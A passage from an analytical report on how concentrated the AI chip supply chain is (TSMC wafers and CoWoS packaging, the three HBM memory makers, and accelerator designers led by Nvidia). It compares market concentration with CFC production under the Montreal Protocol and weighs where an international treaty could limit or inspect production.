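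Current accelerators use newer processes. According to Heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors and AMD's MI300 series on 4-nanometre variants, which the company counts as part of its 5-nanometre generation. Designers are now moving to 3 nanometres. TrendForce (2026), a Taipei market research firm, cites an analyst's estimate that orders from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom will help raise TSMC's 3-nanometre output from 150,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026 to 180,000 early in the fourth quarter.

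These wafers are a small part of what TSMC makes. It shipped about 4.5 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026 and earned a third of its revenue from the 3-nanometre generation, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). At 150,000 to 180,000 a month, 3-nanometre wafers would be 10% to 12% of the total. A limit on the newest processes would therefore not affect most of TSMC's wafers, but it would affect the most profitable ones.

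### TSMC's share, and where the 90% and 92% figures come from

TSMC took a record 72.5% of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The table gives the other shares for that quarter from The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and TrendForce's annual figures from Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

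| Share of foundry revenue | 2024 | 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 64.4% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Samsung | 9.4% | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| SMIC | 5.7% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| UMC | 5.2% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| GlobalFoundries | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| HHI from these five | 4,320 | 5,000 | 5,350 |
| Effective number of firms | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Including smaller foundries would add fewer than 20 points to the latest index. Even this broad market is several times as concentrated as world CFC production was.

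TSMC's share of the broad market understates its hold on AI chips, because that market includes power-management chips and other cheap parts that many companies can make. Its share of the advanced part has to be estimated. TSMC's sales in the second quarter of 2026 were $40.2 billion. Advanced packaging was approaching 10% of its revenue a year ago, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). If packaging and other services now bring in 15%, wafers bring in the remaining $34.2 billion. Processes of 7 nanometres and below account for 77% of wafer revenue, which would be $26.3 billion.

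The only other sizeable foundries with such processes are Samsung and China's SMIC, whose total foundry sales were $3.26 billion and $3.01 billion. If all of those sales had been advanced chips, TSMC would still have had 81% of the advanced market, and the HHI would have been about 6,700. SMIC mostly sells older chips, and leaving it out raises TSMC's share to 89%. Samsung sells older chips too, so TSMC's true share is probably slightly above 90%, which implies an HHI of more than 8,100. The estimate leaves out the processors that Intel makes for itself.

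Two similar figures often appear without dates. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It, a website with a draft international agreement on AI, put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90%, which is still about right. Other authors write that 92% of leading-edge logic production is in Taiwan. Akimitsu lists this number among market figures for 2025 but cites a 2021 study by Khan and colleagues, so it describes the industry of at least five years ago. Since then, TSMC's gains on Samsung would have raised Taiwan's share, and TSMC's new plant in Arizona would have lowered it. The 92% figure is therefore unreliable as a current estimate of Taiwan's share, and it does not measure TSMC's.

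### Joining the processor to its memory

Each stack of high-bandwidth memory has more than a thousand data connections to the processor, far more than an ordinary circuit board could carry in the space available. TSMC's solution is CoWoS, which stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". In its basic form it works like this:

1. TSMC tests the processor dies, the individual chips cut from a wafer, and discards the faulty ones. The memory makers deliver finished stacks.
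2. On a separate wafer, TSMC makes the interposers. These are thin sheets of silicon with very fine wiring on top and vertical connections running through them.
3. Machines place the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on the interposer wafer and join them to it with microscopic solder bumps.
4. TSMC fills the gaps with resin and grinds down the back of the wafer until the vertical connections are exposed.
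5. It cuts the wafer into modules and mounts each one on a substrate, a small laminated board with larger contacts that connect it to the server. A final test follows.

The interposer wiring is much coarser than the circuits in the processor, so TSMC doesn't need its newest machines to make it. Packaging still limited supply because TSMC had sized its packaging lines for a niche product. When demand for accelerators jumped in 2023, designers could for a time get more processors than packages.

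The packages have also grown. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the company's results call in October 2026 that it was mass-producing packages five times the size of a reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. He thought no other company could do the same. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of the call, reports that TSMC is working on packages of nine and fourteen reticles. A reticle covers about 26 by 33 millimetres, so a five-reticle package covers about 4,300 square millimetres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer can hold at most sixteen packages of that size, or five of the fourteen-reticle size, and fewer in practice because rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle. TSMC is therefore developing a version called CoPoS, which uses panels instead of round wafers.

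Packaging mistakes are expensive because one bad joint can ruin every part in the package. An accelerator with two processor dies and eight memory stacks has ten parts to join. If each joint succeeds 99% of the time, about one package in ten fails with good processors and memory inside.

Akimitsu estimates from TrendForce data for 2025 that TSMC has about 90% of advanced packaging. The HHI of 8,100 is 90 squared, because Akimitsu leaves out small unnamed firms, which would add little. The definition of the market could matter much more, since TSMC's share depends on which rival methods count as the same product as CoWoS. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that no current alternative matches CoWoS in scale or yield.

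A treaty could be more selective at the packaging stage than at the wafer stage. Smartphones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and their processors are made on the same 3-nanometre lines as AI processors. But phone processors don't need CoWoS packaging. A limit on CoWoS would fall mainly on accelerators, along with some other server and networking chips, so phone makers would have little reason to oppose it.

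### How many plants there are

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that fewer than 20 fabrication facilities matter for AI chips. Fewer still make the processors. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most AI chips used versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants could run. That estimate is becoming outdated as designers move to 3 nanometres and TSMC converts some of its 5-nanometre lines. It also depends on what counts as a plant. TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, for example, consists of several large buildings opened in phases, and an inspector might reasonably count it as one site or as many.

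The Chemical Manufacturers Association's 1981 list implies at least 28 CFC plants: one for each of the nineteen producers, one in each of the six other countries where their affiliates reported output, DuPont's Dutch plant, and one each for the Soviet Union and India. The actual number was certainly higher, because large producers such as DuPont ran several plants in one country. AI chips therefore come from fewer sites than CFCs did, roughly a tenth as many if the count covers only the plants that make the processors.

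Hiding a plant would also be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that any plant able to make frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to conceal. They limit this claim to the next few years and expect it to weaken if dangerous systems can be built with less computing power. For known plants, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests on-site inspections to check that a plant makes only approved designs or stays below a maximum number of chips. If a treaty required a plant to shut down, governments could confirm the shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. The inspectors' task would be fairly easy because AI chips stand out by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, according to the notes on *If Anyone Builds It*.

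### Samsung, Intel, Rapidus and the packaging companies

Samsung is TSMC's most serious rival. Marciniak notes that Nvidia's annual report names both companies as foundries. Samsung also had some spare foundry capacity at the end of 2025, when the share in use fell slightly. TSMC, by contrast, was running its 3- and 5-nanometre lines at full capacity in the second quarter of 2026.

However, Samsung is far too small to replace TSMC. TSMC's advanced wafers brought in about eight times as much revenue as Samsung's whole foundry business in that quarter. DuPont's European rivals had idle plants and might have been able to replace DuPont, but no foundry could do this for TSMC. A designer would also have to adapt its chip to Samsung's process, which takes many months.

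Samsung's share of foundry revenue fell from 12.4% at the start of 2023 to 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026, according to UDN's *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* (2026). Its sales reached about $3.8 billion in one quarter of 2024 and have not returned to that level. Some of its new advanced orders are for base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of HBM stacks, and these do not add to the supply of accelerator processors.

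Intel has advanced plants in the United States and is trying to attract outside customers while it makes its own processors. TrendForce's ranking of the ten largest foundries for the last quarter of 2025 doesn't include it, although the tenth company had sales of only $370 million. If the ranking treats Intel like the others, its sales to outside customers were no higher than that. Rapidus, a Japanese company with government backing, isn't in the ranking either. It aims to begin mass production of 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido in 2027 and has yet to show that it can make them in quantity.

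The competition is stronger in packaging. Intel sells EMIB, a method that connects dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a full interposer. Wei said on the October call that CoWoS was still customers' first choice but conceded that competitors could offer attractive terms in some cases, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). The concession is more informative than the claim about CoWoS because he has an interest in playing down his rivals. Independent packaging companies such as Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor can mount modules on substrates and offer their own versions of the earlier steps, and they don't need a 3-nanometre plant to expand. A limit on TSMC's packaging lines alone would probably push work towards these companies, so a packaging limit would have to include them from the start, but they could not make up for a limit on TSMC's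 processors.

### TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan

TSMC's expansion will do more than its rivals will to change where accelerators come from. Wei said in October that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide. Over the next few years it plans five or six plants for advanced chips and packaging abroad and 13 in Taiwan, or about 70% of the new plants. These include another 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028.

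TSMC has finished the building for a second plant in Arizona and is installing the machines. It expects to start production there in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. Its second plant in Japan will use the 3-nanometre process and should start production in 2028. If TSMC keeps to these dates, three governments will have TSMC 3-nanometre plants on their territory by the end of 2028.

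This will increase the number of states involved but not the number of firms. Washington and Tokyo will be able to inspect or close a plant without relying on Taiwan. They will also be able to keep one running if Taiwan agrees to a limit and they do not. A plant that makes only processors gives a government less independence than it seems to, because the wafers still need advanced packaging and will have to go to Taiwan if the packaging lines are there. Inspectors will also have more sites to visit, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that tracking new chips would become substantially harder if the supply chain spread out.

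TSMC may add more American sites. It has sent a team to assess locations in Texas, and it is talking with Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, about possibly using some of its capacity. Wei said that different forms of cooperation were possible, but that TSMC would have to operate the plant.

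## The case for high-bandwidth memory

A limit on EUV machines would start with one company, and a limit on advanced processors would come close to that. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has three makers, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. If one refused to sell, the other two would take over some of its customers, so a lasting limit would need the consent of all three, or of governments that could compel them. HBM is the layer most like the CFC industry, because its suppliers are large companies with many other products and no single firm can decide for the rest.

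### How a memory stack works

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. Server memory usually sits on modules several centimetres from the processor, and each module exchanges 64 bits at a time. An HBM3E stack sits right beside the processor and exchanges 1,024 bits at a time, and a stack of the newer HBM4 exchanges 2,048.

To build a stack, the maker etches thousands of tiny holes through each die and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias carry data and power between the dies. The maker then grinds the dies down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, piles up eight, twelve or more of them and joins them with microscopic bumps. The base die at the bottom passes data between the memory and the processor. Samsung makes the base dies for its HBM4 on its own 4-nanometre process, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33%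 '껑충'*.

A stack's bandwidth, the amount of data it can move each second, is the number of connections times the speed of each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. The table uses the top speed 박 gives for HBM3E and the speed of Samsung's HBM4, and includes a common type of server module for comparison.

| Memory | Connections | Gigabits per second on each | Gigabytes per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
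| DDR5 server module | 64 | 6.4 | 51 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1,229 |
| HBM4 stack | 2,048 | 11.7 | 2,995 |

Samsung's HBM4 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of HBM3E because it has twice as many connections and each is 22% faster.

AI models need this bandwidth because they use so much data at every step. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and for each token the processor has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. Eight HBM3E stacks could deliver those 70 gigabytes about 140 times a second, but twelve DDR5 modules could do so only about nine times. A processor with the DDR5 modules could therefore produce at most about nine tokens a second for one user, however fast it did the arithmetic. It can serve several users with one pass through the parameters, but it then also has to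 read a stored record of each user's conversation.

### Counting accelerators by their memory

Phones and laptops don't use HBM. Even consumer graphics cards, whose processors resemble AI accelerators, use a cheaper type called GDDR. HBM is therefore a fairly good physical marker of an AI chip, though some networking chips and scientific processors use it too. It is more specific than the large memory mentioned in the notes on If Anyone Builds It. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors out of their enforcement scheme, and a rule based on HBM would leave out almost the same chips. They also count the HBM makers among the suppliers that are few enough to make it feasible to track new AI chips or, in the worst case, halt production.

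Inspectors could check the foundry's count against a count of HBM stacks. If every accelerator of a certain model has eight stacks, eight million stacks are enough for a million accelerators. A designer that received that many stacks and declared only 900,000 accelerators would have to account for the other 800,000 stacks.

Outsiders can already follow part of this trade. The investment bank Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate Samsung's and SK Hynix's HBM sales for the third quarter of 2026, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. It could separate the two companies because they export from different provinces. The statistics also show destinations, and 22% of September's HBM exports went to Malaysia. They give value and weight but not the number of stacks, so a treaty would also need reports from the makers. Still, they reveal more about individual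 firms than the European CFC producers were willing to publish.

### Shares in 2025 and 2026

The revenue shares below come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 4,760 | 2.1 |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% | 4,110 | 2.4 |
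| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 4,170 | 2.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 4,250 | 2.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 3,910 | 2.6 |

Akimitsu gives HBM a concentration index of 4,174 for 2025, with the largest supplier holding about 57% of the market. Those are fourth-quarter values, and the market has since become less concentrated. By the second quarter of 2026 it looked much like American CFC production in 1986, when DuPont had half the market, Allied-Signal had a quarter, and the index was between 3,360 and 3,490.

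Newer figures bring HBM closer still. Bernstein put Samsung's third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, which would make Samsung the leader. That lead is uncertain, because Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two were almost level in the second quarter, when Counterpoint had SK Hynix 17 points ahead. Samsung said on its results call that its share of HBM appeared to have caught up with its share of all DRAM (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속"*). Its DRAM share was 38%. If Micron kept between 18% and 21% of the HBM market, the HHI is roughly 3,600 to 3,700 whether Bernstein or Samsung is right.

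A market with three firms cannot have a concentration index below 3,333, so HBM will stay about as concentrated as American CFC production was, or more so, until a fourth maker gains a significant share. But the HBM shares are worldwide, and HBM is about three to five times as concentrated as world CFC production was.

The two South Korean companies made 83% of HBM by revenue in the second quarter, and Micron made the rest, so the producers' home governments are South Korea and the United States. But Micron also has memory plants in Taiwan and Japan, so a treaty that limited production by location would involve more than those two governments.

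### What the makers would give up

HBM is a modest part of these companies' memory business. Samsung's DRAM revenue was $72.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix's was $55.3 billion, according to TrendForce figures cited in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Bernstein estimates that HBM brought in about 12% of Samsung's DRAM revenue and 14% of SK Hynix's.

A limit on HBM might cost them even less than that, because they could use the wafers for other memory. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that HBM was selling at close to the same price as conventional DRAM. A bit of HBM takes up more wafer area than a bit of ordinary memory, partly because the vias and the wide connection need space, so at equal prices a wafer of ordinary memory brings in more money. Phone and computer makers would welcome the extra supply. The memory makers already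 sell the product they would switch to, whereas DuPont and its rivals had to develop substitutes for CFCs.

This is probably the best reason to think the HBM makers could accept a limit, though it depends on 2026 prices. HBM prices have begun to catch up, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). A limit would also conflict with existing contracts. Samsung has sold its entire HBM supply for 2027, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* reports that long-term contracts cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Governments would have to override those contracts or phase the limit in, as the Montreal Protocol did.

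### The 2026 shortage

Memory prices in 2026 test how quickly output can respond to demand. By late 2025 suppliers had almost run out of DRAM stocks, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). Prices then rose by 80% to 90% in one quarter, according to Counterpoint data in GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026), and device makers began to put less memory in each product. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion a year later, according to TrendForce.

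Counterpoint put the growth in shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 4%. News reports disagree on the period. ITHome describes this as growth since the previous quarter, while 조's *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성* gives it as growth over a year. Growth of 4% a quarter would compound to 17% over a year, but even that is small next to revenue, which grew more than fourfold. Samsung's and SK Hynix's lines are already running without a break, and the main new plants will not open until 2028.

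This is encouraging for a treaty. A company or country that tried to escape a limit by building new memory plants would need years, and inspectors could watch the construction. Because supply responds slowly, the makers also have little idle capacity to replace a rival that stopped selling, whereas the European CFC producers had spare capacity in 1986. A glut would change that, and investors already worry about one.

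HBM output is more flexible than total DRAM output. HBM revenue almost doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Higher HBM4 prices may explain part of the increase, but average HBM prices were lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). Much of the growth must therefore have come from larger volumes, and since total DRAM output grew so little, the makers evidently shifted capacity from ordinary memory to HBM.

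### Ordinary memory plants

The same plants can make high-bandwidth and ordinary memory, at least up to the point where the dies need vias and stacking. Capacity can also shift back to ordinary memory. When SK Hynix's HBM4 was delayed in 2026, the company switched some of its lines to ordinary server and mobile memory, according to TrendForce's analysis.

Akimitsu argues that a concentration index is informative when the market is defined by where substitution is hard, and that HBM has few or no ready substitutes. That definition is reasonable for buyers, who can't put ordinary memory into a processor designed for HBM. For makers the relevant market is wider, because any advanced DRAM producer could learn to make HBM. In the third quarter of 2026 Samsung had 38% of the DRAM market, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global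 DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Those shares give an HHI of about 2,800, equivalent to 3.6 firms of equal size. The potential HBM industry is therefore less concentrated than the present one, but still more than twice as concentrated as world CFC production.

Limiting DRAM wafers would be a poor way to control HBM, since most of them become memory for phones, computers and servers. Samsung alone makes 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month. Inspectors would do better to count finished HBM stacks where the makers assemble and test them, and to check that no other memory plant had installed stacking equipment.

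### Accelerators with other memory

Designers can also build accelerators without HBM. Google's first TPU, which went into service in 2015, used ordinary DDR3 memory, and Google's engineers later reported that memory bandwidth held back most of the models they tested on it. GDDR is a better substitute than DDR3. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, reaches about 1.8 terabytes a second with GDDR7, less than a fifth of what eight HBM3E stacks could deliver at top speed. It has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the 70-gigabyte model in the earlier example would need at least three cards, which would have to exchange data over slower links.

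Another approach is to keep the parameters in SRAM, a fast kind of memory built into the processor. SRAM takes up a lot of space, so each chip holds little. The first processor from the American company Groq holds 230 megabytes, so the same model would need more than 300 of them. Its rival Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole wafer, which holds 44 gigabytes. These designs can be very fast for a single user, but they need far more processor silicon for each gigabyte of the model.

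A refusal to sell HBM would therefore slow AI computing and make it more expensive without ending it, much as a refusal to sell EUV machines would. It would take effect sooner than an EUV refusal because every new accelerator needs new HBM stacks. Designers would need time to redesign their chips to work without HBM, and those that had already chosen SRAM would gain customers. A treaty that defined AI chips by their HBM alone would miss both the redesigned chips and the SRAM chips.

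### Qualification by customers

A memory maker cannot sell HBM for an accelerator until the accelerator's designer has qualified it by testing that the stacks run reliably with the processor. Even SK Hynix, the leading supplier, had trouble with the data signals in its HBM4, which delayed approval and pushed full production back to the third quarter of 2026. Samsung had earlier struggled to increase its sales of HBM3-generation memory to Nvidia, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (2026).

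A company that has never made HBM would probably take longer than either of them. But Samsung more than doubled its share in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so an established DRAM maker can recover quickly from a bad generation. Qualification would also be a weaker barrier under a treaty than it is in the market, because a buyer with no other source might accept slower or less reliable stacks that Nvidia would reject.

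For now, Nvidia's approval matters more than any other customer's. TrendForce estimated that the company accounted for 66% of world HBM demand in 2025 and would account for 58% in 2026.

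## The case for the designers of AI accelerators

Nvidia looks more like DuPont than any other company in the AI chip supply chain. It sells more AI accelerators, the product a treaty would limit, than anyone else. DuPont made half of American CFCs in 1986 and perhaps a fifth of the world's. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the AI computing power that the main designers shipped between April and June 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*). Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier.

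Like DuPont, Nvidia is a US company. The US government already uses licences to control which Nvidia chips can be exported, but limiting domestic sales would require separate legal powers, like those the Environmental Protection Agency used to set DuPont's CFC allowance. DuPont's support for international limits influenced other producers, and Nvidia's probably would too, although Nvidia would give up a far larger share of its income.

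Nvidia also knows most of its big customers. Most accelerators end up with five companies, whereas CFCs ended up in billions of aerosol cans. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Epoch AI, which counts Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as hyperscalers, estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

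But Nvidia's sales are spreading to more customers. Its revenue from smaller cloud providers and other businesses almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion, so the hyperscalers' share of its data-centre sales fell from about 69% to 56%. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro also build many of the servers that use its chips, and a billing address may not show where a chip ends up. After American export controls began, the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22%, according to a JPMorgan report described in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025. Its board has since set up a committee on national security and export controls, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*.

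### Merchant chips and custom chips

Nvidia and AMD sell merchant chips, which any customer can buy if export rules allow it. Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium), Microsoft (Maia) and Meta (MTIA) design custom chips, mainly for their own data centres. Nvidia's GPUs began as graphics processors and can do many kinds of parallel calculation. A custom chip does a narrower range of work, so its designer can leave out whatever that work does not need. A cloud company that designs its own chips also avoids Nvidia's gross margin, which was about 75% in the October quarter.

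Cloud companies rarely do all of the design work. According to Epoch AI, Google decides on the architecture of its TPU, meaning which units the chip contains and how they work together. The American chip company Broadcom turns this into a physical layout that a foundry can print, orders the chips from TSMC and oversees production. Google then buys the TPUs from Broadcom. Taiwan's MediaTek also works with Google, and two smaller Taiwanese firms, Alchip and Global Unichip, do similar work. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips reached $16.7 billion in the three months to August 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier.

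Merchant and custom chips are getting harder to tell apart. Google and Amazon rent out their chips through their cloud services, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, uses both companies' chips. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal under which Anthropic leases Google's TPUs. In effect, Google now competes with Nvidia for customers.

A treaty that limited only merchant sales would miss a large part of the supply. Google held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and TPUs made up nearly four-fifths of that, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by limiting production, whether or not producers sold what they made. But accelerator designers don't manufacture their own chips. Under rules like the Protocol's, TSMC's output would count as Taiwan's production, and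 the accelerators that Nvidia or Google brought into the United States would count as American consumption.

### Nvidia's share by revenue, units and computing power

Estimates of Nvidia's share run from under 60% to about 90%, depending on what the analyst counts.

| What is counted | Period | Nvidia's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip revenue | 2023–2025 | 83% | JPMorgan, in NDTV Profit |
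| AI processor revenue | March 2026 | about 85% | Morgan Stanley, in AIMultiple |
| Chips used in large AI projects | 2026 | about 90% | New York Times, in Hindustan Times |
| Purchases of HBM | 2026 forecast | 58% | TrendForce |
| Computing power shipped | April–June 2026 | 62.5% | Epoch AI, in Hindustan Times |

Akimitsu gives a 2025 share of 86% but no HHI, because calculating one requires the other firms' shares. Akimitsu labels the figure an analyst estimate in a note to the table but credits it in the text to the 2021 study by Khan and colleagues, which cannot be the source of a 2025 share. The figure is probably sound, since it is close to the other revenue estimates, but it should not be treated as a measurement.

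Company accounts give a rough check on the revenue figures. AMD's data-centre business brought in $8.5 billion in the three months to September 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue makes up 81% of the combined total for that business, Broadcom's AI chips and Nvidia's data-centre business, or 78% using Nvidia's July quarter of $89 billion. The total leaves out Amazon's and Huawei's chips but includes AMD's ordinary server processors and Nvidia's networking equipment.

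Share by units is harder to determine. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it receives. Unit counts can also mislead because they count small and large chips equally. Castellano (2026) makes this point to investors in *Data Center AI Chips Could Change the Winners*, since cloud companies buy different chips for different jobs.

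Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia delivered a million H100s and Google a million TPUv7s, each would have supplied half of the chips, but Google would have supplied about 70% of the computing power. The Montreal Protocol likewise weighted each CFC by its ozone depletion potential. A treaty on AI chips would probably need a similar weighting, even though a chip's performance on paper can differ from its performance in use.

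Prices explain most of the gap between Nvidia's share of chip revenue and its share of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to make. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would charge $25,600. If a design partner made an identical chip for a cloud company at a 50% margin, it would charge $12,800. If each sold the same number, they would supply equal computing power, but Nvidia would have two-thirds of their combined revenue. Epoch AI values a TPU at what Google pays Broadcom, so whatever Google earns by renting it out does not count as chip revenue. To have 80% of the revenue and 62.5% of the computing power, Nvidia would have to earn about 2.4 times as much as its rivals per unit of computing power, which is plausible with margins like these.

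Only the computing-power estimates cover enough firms to calculate an HHI. Hindustan Times quotes shares for the second quarter of 2026 of 62.5% for Nvidia, 25.4% for Google, 4.6% for Amazon, 4.1% for AMD and 3.2% for China's Huawei. These give an HHI of about 4,600, equivalent to a market of 2.2 equal-sized firms. That is higher than the HHI for HBM or for American CFC production in 1986, and about four to six times the HHI for world CFC production.

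Neither the uncertainty in the estimates nor the missing firms changes the broad result. Epoch AI's 90% intervals typically extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. If Google's figure were wrong by that much, the index would be between 4,270 and 5,080. The index also covers only five firms, leaving out Microsoft's and Meta's chips. If the missing designers had 5% of the total, it would be about 4,150.

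### CUDA and the cost of switching

Unlike buyers of CFC-12, customers who switch away from Nvidia have to change their software. An AI developer usually writes programs in a general framework such as PyTorch. The framework passes each operation, such as multiplying two large matrices, to a library of routines for the particular chip. These routines divide the work among thousands of small processing units and move data to and from memory at the right moment. On Nvidia's chips, the routines run on CUDA, a software platform Nvidia has developed since the 2000s. Large developers add hand-tuned routines of their own, which are the hardest part to move.

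AMD's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA is ROCm. AMD says the two platforms' tools are not directly interchangeable, though its HIPIFY program translates some CUDA code. Amazon says PyTorch and other common tools run on its Trainium chips without modification, but it has a commercial interest in that claim. Anna Wu, an investment strategist quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks moving away from Nvidia is still slow and costly.

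The newest evidence suggests that Nvidia's hold is weakening. JPMorgan's report quotes an AI developer who needed six to twelve months to get models running on AMD chips a year ago and now needs three days, because newer AI models do most of the engineering. This is one customer's account, and getting a model to run is easier than matching its efficiency on Nvidia's chips. But if AI models can do this work for one developer, they can probably do it for others. The report also found that AMD's chips ranked ahead of Nvidia's in a comparison of inference (running trained models) that accounted for memory and communication between chips. In another test, Google's TPUs compared well with Nvidia's GB300 at most speeds tested.

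JPMorgan also puts Nvidia's share of future computing deals with leading AI developers at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025. The earlier figure looks like a different measure, Nvidia's share of chip revenue over those years, so the real fall may be smaller. The leading developers are also the customers best able to switch. Nvidia's share of computing power has been at least 58% in every quarter since the start of 2025, so any shift towards its rivals is not yet clear in deliveries.

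### How easily a new designer can enter

A designer needs engineers, design software and suppliers, but it does not need a factory. Akimitsu finds that three firms hold 74% of the market for chip design software, with an index of 2,030, well below the figures for lithography, packaging or HBM. A company without enough engineers can hire Broadcom or MediaTek. Starting a design company is evidently much easier than selling many chips. Peddie, in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, counts 108 companies that design AI processors, but one of them has 95% of the market by this count, and only about 25 are likely to survive to 2030.

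Supply is a bigger obstacle to newcomers than design. At the end of October 2026, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion worth of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the latest increase came from multi-year memory contracts. Nvidia expects to take $203 billion of the total in its financial year ending January 2028. A newcomer has to find HBM and packaging that Nvidia and the other large buyers have not already reserved.

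This obstacle would shrink if Nvidia alone agreed to a limit. If it halved its output and no other designer did, TSMC and the memory makers would have spare capacity, and Google, AMD and Amazon already have designs that could use it. They would have to wait several months for finished wafers, and they could not simply take HBM stacks built for Nvidia's chips, but nobody would have to build a new plant. An agreement between firms would therefore be easiest to get round at the design layer, because the other designers could replace Nvidia far more quickly than anyone could replace ASML or TSMC.

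Some designers can do without the usual suppliers. Groq, whose first processor kept its data in SRAM instead of HBM, licensed its technology to Nvidia in December 2025, and Samsung makes the resulting chip, according to AIMultiple. Nvidia can buy access to a rival approach, but a treaty could not rely on it to do so every time.

### Designers under one government

The weakness largely disappears if the American government imposes the limit. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, all American, supplied 96.6% of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimates for the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft, Meta and Broadcom are American too. That one government could therefore bind nearly all the leading designers outside China, and none of them would gain customers from another's restraint. Covering nine-tenths of the supply of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986 took about four parties, even with the EEC counted as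 one.

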